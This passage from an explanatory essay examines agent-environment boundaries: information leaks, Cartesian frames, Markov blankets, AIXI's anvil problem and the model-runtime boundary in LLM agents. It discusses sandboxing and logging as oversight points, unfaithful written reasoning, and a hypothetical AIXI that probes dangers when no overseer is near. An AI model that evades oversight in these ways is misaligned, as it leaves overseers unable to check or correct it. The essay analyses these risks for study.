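- the passive boundary $P$, which the environment mainly controls, and which we can interpret as its perceptions;
- the environment $E$.

These parts need not be separate regions of space. Critch measures what leaks in and what leaks out as follows:

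$$\text{Infil}(\phi) := \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \geq 0}\; \text{Mut}_{W^\omega \sim \phi}\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid (V_t, A_t, P_t)\big)$$

$$\text{Exfil}(\phi) := \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \geq 0}\; \text{Mut}_{W^\omega \sim \phi}\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid (A_t, P_t, E_t)\big)$$

"Mut" is conditional mutual information, $W^\omega$ is a whole history of the world, and $\phi$ is a probability distribution over such histories. "Agg" is any way of combining the values from all time steps into a single value, such as an average or a maximum.

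Infiltration is the leak $L_t$ with the agent's actions counted as part of its state, so it includes action corruption. For example, if a bystander grabs a robot's arm, the arm's next position depends on something other than the robot's viscera, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is leakage in the opposite direction, as when the encryption chip's power use reveals its key. The boundary is perfect if both are zero.

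The choice of "Agg" can greatly affect the measured infiltration. Suppose that in a run of 10,000 steps, the environment can write to the agent's memory only at step 5,000, when it writes one fair bit. The average infiltration is 0.0001 bits per step, and the maximum is 1 bit. The maximum is more informative if a single bit can ruin the agent.

Critch also connects infiltration to decisions. His decision rules take the viscera and both parts of the boundary as input and give probabilities for the next viscera and actions. Because a rule ignores the environment, it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. One measure of error he suggests is the average extra surprise from predicting the system with the rule instead of the true probabilities. By this measure, the error of the best rule in a given step equals the infiltration in that step. Infiltration is therefore the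 smallest error, in bits per step, that results from describing an agent as if it had a Cartesian boundary.

A boundary can be crossed without being violated. Critch imagines two paramecia (single-celled organisms) that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If each one's own decision rule leads it to open up, he doesn't count the exchange as a violation. But the infiltration formula has no term for consent, so it could assign the same number of bits to a surgeon's intrusion, which the patient agreed to, as to a mugger's.

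### A memory bit that the environment can overwrite

We can calculate the leak exactly for an agent with a single bit of memory, $M_t$. In each step, with probability $q$, the environment overwrites this bit with the value of a fair bit $E_t$ that no sensor reads. Otherwise, the memory bit keeps its value. The agent's percepts are irrelevant here.

Suppose first that you know the memory's present value but not the environment's bit. The memory changes only if the environment overwrites it with a different value, which has probability $q/2$. Your uncertainty about the next value is therefore $H(q/2)$.

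Now suppose you learn the environment's bit as well. Half the time it equals the memory's value. Overwriting then makes no difference, and you have no uncertainty. The other half of the time the bits differ, so the memory will change with probability $q$, and your uncertainty is $H(q)$. On average it is half of $H(q)$. The leak is the difference:

$$I(M_{t+1};\,E_t \mid M_t) = H\!\left(\tfrac{q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q)$$

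At $q = 0.1$ this is $0.286 - 0.234$, or about 0.052 bits per step. At $q = 1$ the memory is always a copy of the environment's last bit, and the leak is 1 bit.

The value 0.052 is easier to understand as the amount of information the memory gives about the environment, since mutual information is the same in both directions. The memory changes in 5% of steps. When it does, you can be certain of the environment's bit, which you had thought equally likely to be 0 or 1, so these steps contribute 0.05 bits. In the remaining steps, the lack of change makes it slightly more likely that the two bits match, which contributes the other 0.002 bits.

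### Disturbance without a leak

The random digit that replaces the memory bit with probability $q$ could instead be noise, unrelated to anything we count as environment. Knowing $E_t$ would then no longer help to predict the memory, so the leak would be exactly zero, but the memory would be just as unreliable as before.

In practice, the measured leak could easily depend on how someone models chance. Critch's model allows the step from one state of the world to the next to be random, so someone modeling a computer can treat a cosmic ray as part of the environment, on its way to the chip, or as a random event in the chip. The leak is positive in the first case and zero in the second, although the same particle flips the same bit. Finding the decision rule that best describes the agent doesn't reveal the problem either. The rule "keep the bit, but flip it one time in twenty" describes the noisy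 agent perfectly, so its error is zero, even though nobody designed the agent to follow it.

We therefore need a separate measure of damage. Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* supplies one from computer security. For a program with trusted and untrusted inputs, it distinguishes two ways the trusted output can go wrong. Contamination is the amount of untrusted information in the output, $I(U_{\text{in}}, T_{\text{out}} \mid T_{\text{in}})$. This has the same form as our leak, with the environment as the untrusted input. Suppression is the amount of trusted information that nobody can recover from the output, $H(T_{\text{in}} \mid T_{\text{out}})$.

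For our memory bit, suppression is the uncertainty about the old value that remains after you see the new one. If the old value was equally likely to be 0 or 1, it equals $H(q/2)$, or 0.286 bits at $q = 0.1$, whether the overwriting digit came from the environment or from noise. The table compares these two cases with two others.

| What happens in each step | Leak (bits) | Information lost (bits) | Chance that the memory is wrong |
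|---|---|---|---|
| An environment bit overwrites the memory with probability 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.286 | 5% |
| Noise overwrites the memory with probability 0.1 | 0 | 0.286 | 5% |
| An environment bit enters a spare cell beside the memory | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| A fault always flips the memory | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The spare cell corresponds to one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a program that outputs the trusted input alongside the untrusted one. They count this as contamination even if the user ignores the untrusted input.

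Suppression isn't a complete measure of damage either. Clarkson and Schneider count no loss when a program scrambles its output in a known and reversible way, because a user who knows how it was scrambled can undo it. But if a fault always flips the memory, an agent that doesn't know about the fault will be wrong every time. Google found a similar case in a faulty processor core whose encryption errors only that core could undo.

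A common repair for unreliable memory makes the difference between leak and damage plainer still. Clarkson and Schneider show that less information is lost if you send a message three times and let the receiver take the majority, provided that each digit is more likely to arrive intact than not. Let our agent store its bit in three cells, each exposed at $q = 0.1$ to its own bit of the environment. The leak into the three cells is three times as large as before, about 0.156 bits. But a majority vote now gives the wrong answer in only 0.7% of steps, and the loss falls from 0.286 bits to 0.062. More of the environment gets in, and the agent remembers better. (If we measure the leak after the vote instead, it is only about 0.009 bits, so we have to say at which point in the cycle we are measuring.)

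The number of bits leaked is also a poor guide to how much harm a leak can do. Suppose that at each step an anvil has a one-in-a-million chance of landing on the agent, with no warning in its percepts. If the anvil always destroys the agent, the leak is $H(0.000001)$, or about 0.00002 bits per step. The spare cell is harmless but leaks roughly 50,000 times as much.

A leak of zero is reassuring only if $\phi$ includes the conditions one is worried about. If the histories in $\phi$ include no falling anvils, the leak is exactly zero, however fragile the agent. The leak is also zero if the influence is constant. If the environment's bit is always 1, it carries no information, even if it keeps overwriting the memory. Similarly, if Thompson had kept his laboratory at one temperature, he would have measured no influence of temperature on his circuit.

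### What an agent can identify from its senses

So far we have compared the agent with its environment from the outside. Ay and Löhr (2015), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, ask how much of the world is accessible from the agent's own perspective. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the aspects of the world that affect an animal and that it can affect. A bee's Umwelt contains much less than we see in the same meadow.

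Ay and Löhr define an agent's world as a collection of distinctions. A distinction is a set of world states, such as all those in which a flower is open. The collection must be closed under "not", "and" and "or", so an agent that can distinguish open flowers and yellow flowers can also distinguish flowers that are both. Mathematicians call such a collection a σ-algebra. Ay and Löhr give two versions of this collection.

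The intrinsic world, $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$, contains what the agent could in principle find out. Two world states are the same in $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ if, for every series of actions the agent might take, they give the same probabilities for all its current and future sensor readings, so the agent could not tell them apart even with unlimited experience.

The extrinsic world, $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ext}}$, contains the distinctions that an outside observer who knows the laws of the world would attribute to the agent. It starts with the distinctions that affect the agent's immediate sensor readings. It then adds any distinctions that affect the probabilities of those one step later, under each possible action, and this repeats until nothing new appears.

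Ay and Löhr prove that $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ always lies inside $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ext}}$, and that the two can differ. Their example is a world with five states and an agent that only watches, through a sensor that reads 0 or 1.

| World state | Sensor reading | Next world state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 2 or 3, equally likely |
| 2 | always 0 | 4 |
| 3 | always 1 | 4 |
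| 4 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 |

The agent's readings are like a series of fair coin tosses whether the world starts in state 1 or state 4. From state 1, the world moves to state 2 or 3, either of which fixes the second reading, but the two are equally likely. The agent can therefore never tell whether the world started in state 1 or state 4, and $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ groups states 1, 4 and 5 together. An observer who knows the laws has to keep state 1 separate, because it leads to states with a fixed reading and state 4 does not. Hence $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ext}}$ groups only states 4 and 5 together.

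Ay and Löhr conclude that an agent's operation can depend on distinctions that it cannot identify from its own sensors and actuators. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, another set of laws always predicts the same readings using only the agent's own distinctions. In the example, the agent could believe that state 1 leads straight to state 4, and no reading would count against this. They therefore take $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ to be the agent's Umwelt.

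This result concerns what an agent can identify rather than side channels. In Ay and Löhr's model, the world affects the agent only through its sensors, so the Cartesian condition holds. An agent can therefore have a perfect boundary and predict its percepts as well as possible, but still be wrong about how the world works.

If we add a side channel, neither version of the agent's world includes it, because both definitions start from what the sensors respond to. In the memory bit example, suppose the environment's bit can change what the agent remembers but never affects a sensor reading. Two world states that differ only in that bit then count as the same in both $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ and $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ext}}$.

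### Changing the agent's functions

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that doesn't start from the sensors. It treats an agent as three functions: sensors that turn the state of the world into observations, a policy that turns observations into chosen actions, and actuators that carry out those actions. An agent is sensitive to a state of the world if that state changes any of these functions. The paper's examples include a simulated agent that must find a resource to keep its eyesight sharp, and one that can grow or lose limbs.

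Sensitivity helps locate an influence. A scratched camera lens changes the sensor function, a psychedelic mushroom changes the policy and perhaps the senses, and a jammed motor changes the actuators. All three could produce the same number of bits of infiltration, but they need different repairs. If sensitivity describes what a state would do to the agent, it also doesn't depend on how often the state occurs. An agent is sensitive to an anvil on its head even if no anvil ever falls, whereas Critch's measure would be zero.

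Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary simulated agents already count as sensitive under this definition. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns through rewards that depend on the state of the environment and change the agent's policy. These rewards come in through a designed channel, so sensitivity by itself doesn't separate learning from interference. Simulated agents differ from animals in that their environment usually can't alter their learning algorithm, their basic set of actions or the kinds of senses they have, while no part of a living body is protected in this way.

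Christov-Moore and colleagues add the term "vulnerability" for the extent to which an agent's sensitivity may make it harder to stay out of terminal states. A state is terminal if the agent's sensors, policy and actuators no longer work in it and the agent cannot recover. The end of a round in a video game is not terminal in this sense, because the program resets everything and the agent plays again. In terms of vulnerability, the anvil matters a great deal and the spare memory cell hardly at all, although the memory cell ranks higher in bits. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe vulnerability in words and give no formula comparable to Critch's. Calculating it would require a model of both the agent's machinery and its surroundings, to work out which future states the agent could still reach after each kind of damage.

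## Is the boundary a fact about the world or a choice of description?

The leak measures all start from a decision about which parts of the world count as the agent, and a defender of the Cartesian boundary can dispute that decision. If something affects an agent without passing through its senses, the defender can say that we put the boundary in the wrong place, move it further in so that the influence has to cross it, and call the crossing a percept. A psychedelic drug, for example, may bypass the eyes and the tongue, but it doesn't bypass the receptors on the nerve cells it acts on. If the agent begins at those receptors, the drug is an unusual input that crosses the boundary like any other.

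The philosopher Jakob Hohwy draws a line of this kind around the mind. Clark's *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* reports that Hohwy's mind begins where receptors deliver signals about the outside world, the position of the limbs and the state of the inner organs. It ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain's signals for movement leave, so the stomach and the muscles are outside it. Hohwy argues that if you know the states at this boundary and what the system already expects, knowing about causes further out doesn't help you predict what it will do. This is roughly the Cartesian condition, applied to a brain. But a drug in the blood can act on nerve cells that are not sensory receptors, so to treat every drug as a percept, the defender has to draw the boundary further in than Hohwy does.

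### Moving the line inwards

The memory bit that the environment overwrites with probability 0.1 in each step leaked 0.052 bits when we counted it as part of the agent. If we count it as part of the environment instead, overwriting it is an event in the environment, and the agent learns the bit's value through a percept at each step. The agent then has no internal state left to disturb, so the leak is zero. Nothing physical has changed, and the memory is still wrong in 5% of steps.

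The agent inside the redrawn boundary has no memory of its own and is just a fixed rule that turns the current readings into an action. AIXI chooses its actions using its whole history, and the guarantee on its predictions assumes that this history is accurate. An agent that reads its history from a record outside the boundary learns what the record contains now, which may not be what happened. Moving the boundary therefore keeps the agent separate from its environment, but the theorems about AIXI don't apply to that agent.

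The program that stores this rule is physical too, and a particle can alter it. So the defender has to move the program outside the boundary as well, which leaves a processor that runs whatever program it reads. The processor has no policy of its own, since it could run a chess program or a payroll program equally well. Processors also make mistakes, and their behaviour can depend on temperature. If the defender counts the processor's temperature and defects as inputs too, only the laws of physics remain inside the boundary, and these are not an agent, even though nothing in the environment can disturb them.

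For any single influence, we can usually draw the boundary so that it counts as an input. But the theory needs a single boundary that makes every influence an input and still has something with a policy inside it. If an anvil crushes a robot, no boundary drawn inside the robot helps much, because nothing is left there to receive the percept.

We choose where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. Once we have drawn it, whether the environment affects the agent only through the designed inputs is a fact about the world, which we could test by experiment.

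### The limit of control in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have to draw a line between agent and environment whenever they set up a problem. By the usual convention, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. The line marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge, and it is often well inside the body. A robot's motors and joints usually count as part of the environment. So does the calculation of its reward, even if the robot's own computer does it, because an agent that could set its reward at will would have no task.

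Taken strictly, this convention leaves almost nothing inside the boundary of a physical agent, since the agent doesn't have absolute control over a memory cell that a stray particle can flip. The convention is useful because people apply it to an idealised description in which the agent's memory is perfect.

In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) examines how much depends on where the boundary is drawn. His main example is a program that learns to play a video game from the image on the screen, which programmers usually shrink first because it is so large. The program runs in exactly the same way whether we count the shrinking as the environment's last step or the agent's first. But the choice changes the optimal value function, $Q^*(s,a)$, which gives the total reward to expect (with later rewards counting for less) if the agent takes action $a$ in state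 $s$ and then acts as well as possible. The function changes because two full images can have different values and still look the same after shrinking.

Jiang gives a small numerical example. Two situations, A and B, are equally likely, and the only possible action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell A from B and can only estimate the reward as 0.5 in both. If we draw the boundary so that A and B are separate states, both estimates are wrong, with an average squared error of 0.25. If we draw it after the point where A and B become indistinguishable, there is a single state with a random reward that averages 0.5, so the estimate is exactly right.

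A guarantee of the usual kind promises that the learner will earn, on average, at least

$$v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

where $v^*$ is the best possible average reward, $C$ depends on how thoroughly the data cover the possible actions (here it is 1), and $\epsilon$ is the error due to limited data (take it to be 0). The last term, $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$, is the smallest average squared error among the estimates the learner can represent. With one merged state, the guarantee is 0.5. With two separate states it is $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25}$, or −0.5, which is worthless because the reward is never below 0. The learner earns 0.5 on average in either case.

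So a theorem about an agent can become useless when only the description changes. But Jiang finds that many algorithms do the same calculation wherever a theorist draws the boundary, once the programmer has decided how the learner represents its estimates. The boundary also doesn't affect the average reward that a given policy earns from the start of a task, although it does affect which policy counts as optimal.

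The exceptions are algorithms that return the world to an earlier state. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, chooses a move by playing out many possible futures from the present state, so it has to recreate that state repeatedly. In a simulated game, it could copy the computer's entire memory, including the part that generates the game's "random" numbers. The dice will then fall the same way in every replay that makes the same moves, so the planner in effect knows every future random outcome. Or it could restart the game and reproduce the observations and actions so far, but the next roll of the dice may then differ. Both are legitimate ways to recreate the present state, but they correspond to different boundaries.

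A learner can gain nothing from copying such a planner, which is optimal under a different boundary. Jiang shows this with an example structured like the following game. The player ends by guessing how a hidden coin has landed, and earlier moves can make heads more likely. An ordinary player should use those moves to bias the coin toward heads, then guess heads. A planner that knows how the coin will land always guesses correctly, so it has no reason to bias the coin and may play the earlier moves at random.

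However, all of Jiang's boundaries are at points along the designed channel from the game to the learner, and the game can't rewrite the learner at any of them. His results show how much freedom we have in placing the boundary along a channel, but they give no reason to think that moving it will remove a side channel.

### The boundary as an abstraction

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that agents have boundaries in a coarse description of the world but not in a detailed one. He compares this to modelling distant stars. Each star is a mass of churning plasma, but to work out its effect on another star far away, you need little more than its total mass, its momentum and the position of its centre of mass. A model that treats each star as a point therefore works well, although real stars are not points. Similarly, there may be no line between agent and environment at the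 level of atoms, but a good coarse model can still contain an agent, an environment and a few quantities that connect them.

Wentworth divides the world into the system, the things far away from it, and the noisy variables in between. The noise wipes out most of the detail. Some information about the distant things still affects the system, and Wentworth calls a summary of it the agent's input. The agent's output is a summary of the information about the system that affects the things far away. Someone sitting at a laptop can read the number on the screen but can't detect the voltage of a single transistor, so the number is part of the laptop's output and the voltage isn't. An engineer who touches a probe to the transistor is no longer "far away" in Wentworth's sense, which need not mean physical distance.

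An agent may therefore not know its own inputs. In Hutter's two-machine model, the agent reads exactly the percept that the environment wrote. In Wentworth's model, the input is a summary of the environment, and the data pass through noise before they reach the agent. Suppose a driver approaches a red traffic light in fog. The input is that the light is red, but the driver sees a pinkish blur and has to infer the colour from it.

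One advantage of this view is that the exact position of the line matters less. We could say the driver begins at the surface of the eye, at the light-sensitive cells or at the optic nerve. All three carry much the same information about the traffic light, so they lead to much the same summary.

On Wentworth's view, whether a boundary exists is also partly a matter of fact. The abstraction leaks if a low-level detail that should have averaged out makes a difference. The abstraction of Thompson's evolved circuit leaked when its temperature changed, and describing the circuit differently would not have made it insensitive to heat. But someone still has to choose what counts as far away and how much error the coarse model may have. A coarse model that is almost always accurate can also occasionally fail badly, because the effect of a single particle doesn't average out if it hits the one bit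 that decides what the agent does.

### Tables of options

Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, developed a theory in 2020 that begins with the choice of description. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a Cartesian frame as a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of possible states of the environment, and a function that maps each combination to the resulting world. If both sets are finite, the frame can be written as a table, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's states as columns and a world in each cell.

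Many frames can describe the same worlds. A company, its sales department, and an assistant in that department can each be an agent. What the rest of the department does belongs to the columns in the assistant's frame, but to the rows in the department's frame. Garrabrant and colleagues don't single out one frame as correct. We can even exchange the rows and columns, which turns the environment into the agent.

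Suppose a circuit can set its output high or low, and a PC in the same laboratory is either on or off.

| Circuit's option | PC on | PC off |
|---|---|---|
| Always high | high, on | high, off |
| Always low | low, on | low, off |
| High if the PC is on, otherwise low | high, on | low, off |
| Low if the PC is on, otherwise high | low, on | high, off |

The frame contains no sensors. Instead, Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, defines observing a fact as being able to make one's choice depend on it in any way one likes. Let $S$ be the set of worlds where the fact is true. The agent can observe $S$ if, for any two of its options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it also has an option $a$ that amounts to "$a_0$ if $S$, otherwise $a_1$". That is, for every state $e$ of the environment,

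$$a \cdot e \in S \Rightarrow a \cdot e = a_0 \cdot e, \qquad a \cdot e \notin S \Rightarrow a \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e$$

where $a \cdot e$ is the world in row $a$ and column $e$. With all four rows, the circuit can observe whether the PC is on. If $a_0$ is "always low" and $a_1$ is "always high", for example, the last row does what the definition requires. If we delete the last row, the circuit can no longer observe the PC, even though the third row still responds to it.

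Garrabrant also proves that an agent that can observe a fact is equivalent to two agents, one that acts only when the fact is true and one that acts only when it is false. In our table, the first decides what to do if the PC is on and the second what to do if it is off. Each has two choices, which combine to give the four rows.

The table doesn't show how information about the PC reaches the circuit. Its rows are the same whether the information comes through an input pin that an engineer provided or through the metal tracks that happened to act as an aerial in Bird and Layzell's experiment. An agent can observe a fact in this sense whatever route the information took, so the description doesn't distinguish percepts from side channels.

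Garrabrant's definition still distinguishes input from output. An agent controls a fact if one of its options guarantees that the fact is true and another guarantees that it is false. Our circuit controls whether its output is high. If it could also observe this, it would need an option that makes the output low if it is high and high if it is low, which is impossible. The same reasoning shows that no agent can both observe and control the same fact, except in degenerate frames. Hutter has to build two tapes into his model to separate input from output, whereas Garrabrant derives a separation from the table.

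But an agent can observe a fact in this sense without perceiving it. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and in one state of the environment an anvil destroys it before it can do either. Both cells in the anvil's column contain the same world, so it makes no difference which option the agent copies there. The agent therefore counts as observing the anvil, even if it had no warning. An agent with only one option, such as a stone treated as an agent, observes every fact, including the weather, because any two options we pick for the test are the same one.

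What an agent can observe also depends on how detailed the worlds are. The circuit with only its first two rows can't observe the PC. But if we use coarser worlds that record whether the PC is on and leave out the circuit's output, both rows become "on, off". It then again makes no difference which option the agent copies, so the same circuit counts as observing the PC.

Cartesian frames therefore let us compare boundaries but not find them. Garrabrant and colleagues start by assuming that the agent can freely choose among its options, and within any one frame the agent is still formally separate from its environment. If we have the table, we can work out what the agent observes and controls, but we can't use the mathematics to decide which physical systems should be described by a table.

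### The dispute over Markov blankets

Some researchers hope that statistics can locate the boundary without anyone choosing it. They use the Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates what is inside it from what is outside. It is part of neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes living things as systems that keep themselves in states they can survive in. Friston has suggested that a cell's surface may be a Markov blanket, but that a candle flame can't have one because gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern almost at once. If he is right, cells have boundaries whether or not anyone describes them.

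Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) object in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the term "Markov blanket" is used for two different ideas. They distinguish a "Pearl blanket", which is a tool for inference within a statistical model, from a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a real boundary of the system itself. They accept that research supports the use of Pearl blankets, but think these can support only limited philosophical conclusions. Friston blankets could support more, but only with strong theoretical assumptions. In a summary with the same title, co-author Baltieri (2021) adds that conclusions about what exists need further metaphysical premises.

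The statistics alone don't pick out one boundary. For example, light from a lamp passes through the lens of the eye to the retina, and a signal then travels along the optic nerve to the brain. Suppose we model each stage as depending only on the one before it. Once we know the state of any one stage, knowing the earlier stages doesn't help us predict the later ones. We could therefore draw the boundary at the lens, the retina or the nerve, and all three would meet the same statistical condition.

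The boundary also depends on which variables the model includes. If we add a drug that reaches the brain through the blood, the optic nerve no longer screens the brain from everything outside the skull. A model that left out the blood would have a perfect boundary at the senses. Finding a Markov blanket in a model is therefore weak evidence that no inputs bypass the senses in the real system.

The article drew more than thirty published commentaries. One accepts that the formalism doesn't provide a single principled boundary, but argues that a general theory of agents shouldn't be expected to. On this view, adding further assumptions for each case is reasonable and doesn't make the boundaries mere tools. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is dangerous to treat a feature of a model as a feature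 of the world, but they see a continuum between the two readings of blankets where Bruineberg and colleagues see a sharp divide. *There is no “inference within a model”* is more pessimistic, and argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling whether the mind extends beyond the brain.

Clark had already argued that a blanket need not mark one fixed edge of the mind, since in living things the Markov property picks out "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". Blankets can sit inside larger blankets, as cells sit inside an animal, and they can change over time. Which blanket a theorist emphasises depends partly on what they want to explain.

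One of Clark's examples concerns the face. Havas and colleagues had people read sentences, such as one about a close friend in hospital, and press a button when they finished. Botox injections that stiffened the readers' faces slowed their reading of emotional sentences. Neal and Chartrand later found that strengthening the feedback from people's faces made them faster. Clark concludes that the normal processing of such sentences runs through the face as well as the brain.

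The experiments are good evidence that the face affects how people process emotional language, but they don't show whether the face is part of the mind. Hohwy could reply that the face is outside the mind and that its movements affect the mind through receptors in the skin and muscles. Clark could agree with him about every measurement and still count this loop through the face as part of thinking.

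The outcome of this argument matters little for side channels. Even if Clark is right that an organism has many boundaries, each of them could still leak. But if there are many, we have to say which one we are measuring, as with the messages between OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents.

### A boundary that engineers build on purpose

Engineers build some boundaries into their systems. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes one inside AI agents based on large language models, which are programs trained mainly to predict text. A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers connect it to a runtime, ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. For example, when the model writes a request to search the web, the runtime runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The runtime also determines which tools are available,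 what happens after an error and when the agent stops.

The paper calls the boundary between model and runtime the "Cartesian cut". The name describes how people build the system and is not a claim about minds. Information about the runtime's state has to reach the model as text or some other string of symbols, and the model's instructions to the runtime have to take the same form. In a brain, by contrast, the parts that predict are densely connected to the parts that choose and control actions.

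The paper claims several benefits for the cut. The model can learn from text that records how people solved problems, so it doesn't have to discover everything by trial and error. It can leave calculations to software that does them reliably. Because every request passes through one narrow interface, developers can record the requests, block some tools, or run the model's code in a sandbox, where it can do less damage.

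The narrow interface also has drawbacks. Anything that isn't put into symbols, such as how uncertain the model is, is lost. Small changes in how the runtime words its instructions or stores its notes can change the agent's behaviour, even when the task stays the same. A poorly designed runtime can make a model look less capable than it is, so that a minor repair later produces a sudden jump in ability. The model may also describe a plan fluently without predicting accurately what will happen when it acts. Its written reasoning is easy to read, but may not be the real reason for what it does.

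This boundary is more than a line on a diagram, because moving it changes what the system does. But unlike the wall in Hutter's two-machine model, it doesn't protect the agent's memory. The runtime stores much of that memory and controls how it is presented to the model. If we count only the model as the agent, its environment can edit its record of the past and return it as an ordinary percept. If we also count the runtime, the edit happens inside the agent. The boundary also doesn't protect the hardware that runs the model.

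*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* makes a conceptual argument based on existing research and doesn't test its claims about benefits and drawbacks in a new experiment. It describes two alternatives to the present design. Developers could keep the cut strong by having models only advise while people decide what to do, though persuasive or badly calibrated advice could still do harm. Alternatively, they could train a single system to handle its own memory, choice of actions and recovery from mistakes. This might make the system more robust, but it would leave fewer places where an outsider could check or stop it.

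The paper predicts a drift towards the second design unless someone pushes against it. Developers increasingly train models on the results of using tools, so a model can learn when to stop or try again, which the runtime used to control. The same text may still pass across the interface, but it then reveals less about how the agent makes decisions. Companies may also sell the model and runtime as one product, with the boundary hidden inside it.

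## What mistakes does an agent make if it believes in the boundary?

AIXI cannot redraw the boundary between itself and its environment, even though a theorist can draw an agent's boundary in several places. All of AIXI's hypotheses assume this boundary, so no evidence can count against it.

### The anvil problem

In the standard illustration, a robot controlled by AIXI drops an anvil on its own head to see what will happen. When AIXI plans, it assumes that it will choose every later action by the same formula, from a complete and accurate history. No hypothesis can contradict this assumption, because a hypothesis only outputs percepts and cannot describe a change in how AIXI chooses. Evidence can't correct the assumption either. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence, and an idea that is not among the hypotheses has probability zero,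 which multiplication cannot raise.

Suppose AIXI has ten cycles left and knows the reward each of its controls gives. A red lever gives a reward of 1 each time, and a black lever gives nothing. A button gives 2, but it also sends a current through AIXI's processor that rewrites its program, so that it chooses the black lever in every later cycle. AIXI values pulling the red lever ten times at 10. It values pressing the button at 11, counting 2 for the button and 9 for pulling the red lever in the remaining cycles, so it presses the button and ends up with a total of 2.

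Experience doesn't correct the mistake. Suppose engineers then repair the program, leave the history intact and give AIXI ten more cycles. The history now shows a press of the button, followed by nine pulls of the black lever that gave no reward. AIXI treats those pulls as poor choices, because none of its hypotheses is about which lever it will choose. It learns nothing new about the levers from them, so it values the button at about 11 again. It could learn to avoid a current that merely jammed its arm, because some of its hypotheses describe worlds in which choosing the red lever stops working.

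This example needs only simple arithmetic, so the mistake doesn't come from AIXI being uncomputable. Uncomputability causes a different problem, which is that none of AIXI's hypotheses can fully describe a world that contains AIXI. Soares (2015) points out in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that computable versions have a similar problem. A predictor that considers only programs running for at most $t$ steps per turn needs more than $t$ steps itself, so it assigns zero probability to any world that runs it. A larger hypothesis class might solve that problem, but the agent will still press the button if the new hypotheses only print percepts.

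### Rob and Xia

In his dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger considers whether training or a small change to the hypotheses could solve the anvil problem. The character Rob speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, proposes one fix after another.

Xia first suggests punishing AIXI near danger. If its reward drops a little whenever it lifts the anvil, it will learn to leave the anvil alone, whether or not it understands death. Rob answers that some dangers give no warning. Engineers can train a robot to stay away from cliffs, but not if its job is to rescue climbers, and then a single wrong movement can destroy it. Rob's argument is sound, but it applies to any agent that learns by trial and error.

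Xia next suggests supervised tampering, in which engineers could hold a magnet to one of AIXI's fuses and let it see its right arm slow down. After enough lessons like this, it would have an accurate model of its own hardware. Rob replies that AIXI would learn what its programmers consider dangerous, so it would expect no punishment for a threat they had overlooked. It might also suspect a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, and small punishments wouldn't stop it from jumping to find out. And it would notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, so it would try the cliff edge when nobody was there.

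These replies follow from AIXI's skill at predicting where its rewards come from. Xia suggests a series of growing punishments, so that AIXI will expect a huge one at the edge. Rob points out that this plan relies on the engineers making an excellent predictor predict something false. However, his replies are all about punishment, and he doesn't say why AIXI couldn't learn from the magnet itself. The levers example gives a reason for cases where the magnet changes AIXI's program and not just its arm, although Wyeth has since proposed a modified AIXI that can learn from such cases.

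Xia then objects that people can't predict the effects of a new drug on themselves either. Rob agrees, but says he can learn about himself by watching other people take drugs, suffer brain damage or die, because he is like them. AIXI could predict what happens to other people's brains just as well, but it couldn't apply those predictions to itself. I think this is Rob's best argument, because it depends only on the form of AIXI's hypotheses and would hold however much AIXI knew.

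The rest of the dialogue is mostly about death. AIXI counts rewards only up to a fixed cycle, and Xia proposes treating that cycle as AIXI's death. Rob replies that the programmer sets the cycle in advance, while an anvil can fall at any time. Xia then suggests deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after clear signs of imminent death. Rob replies that someone would have to list every series of camera images that could precede a death. I see no good answer to either of Rob's arguments.

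Xia also suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it will expect to return there if its body is destroyed. Rob replies that if the fear is strong enough to stop AIXI from ever testing this belief, it will probably spread to harmless activities, and if it isn't, AIXI will test the belief and discover the trick. This reply is an argument, but Rob's expectation that one false belief would lead to many others is an intuition about programs that nobody has written.

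### A symbol for death

Xia's most promising proposal is to let the hypotheses print a symbol, DEATH, after which they can print nothing else. Programs that halt would have the same effect. Rob replies that AIXI has never seen the symbol, so the shortest program that fits its history won't contain it. Suppose it takes 30 extra bits to add the rule "print DEATH after an anvil fills the camera's view". The program with this rule then has about a billionth of the weight it would have without it, and AIXI can't gain evidence for the rule while it is alive.

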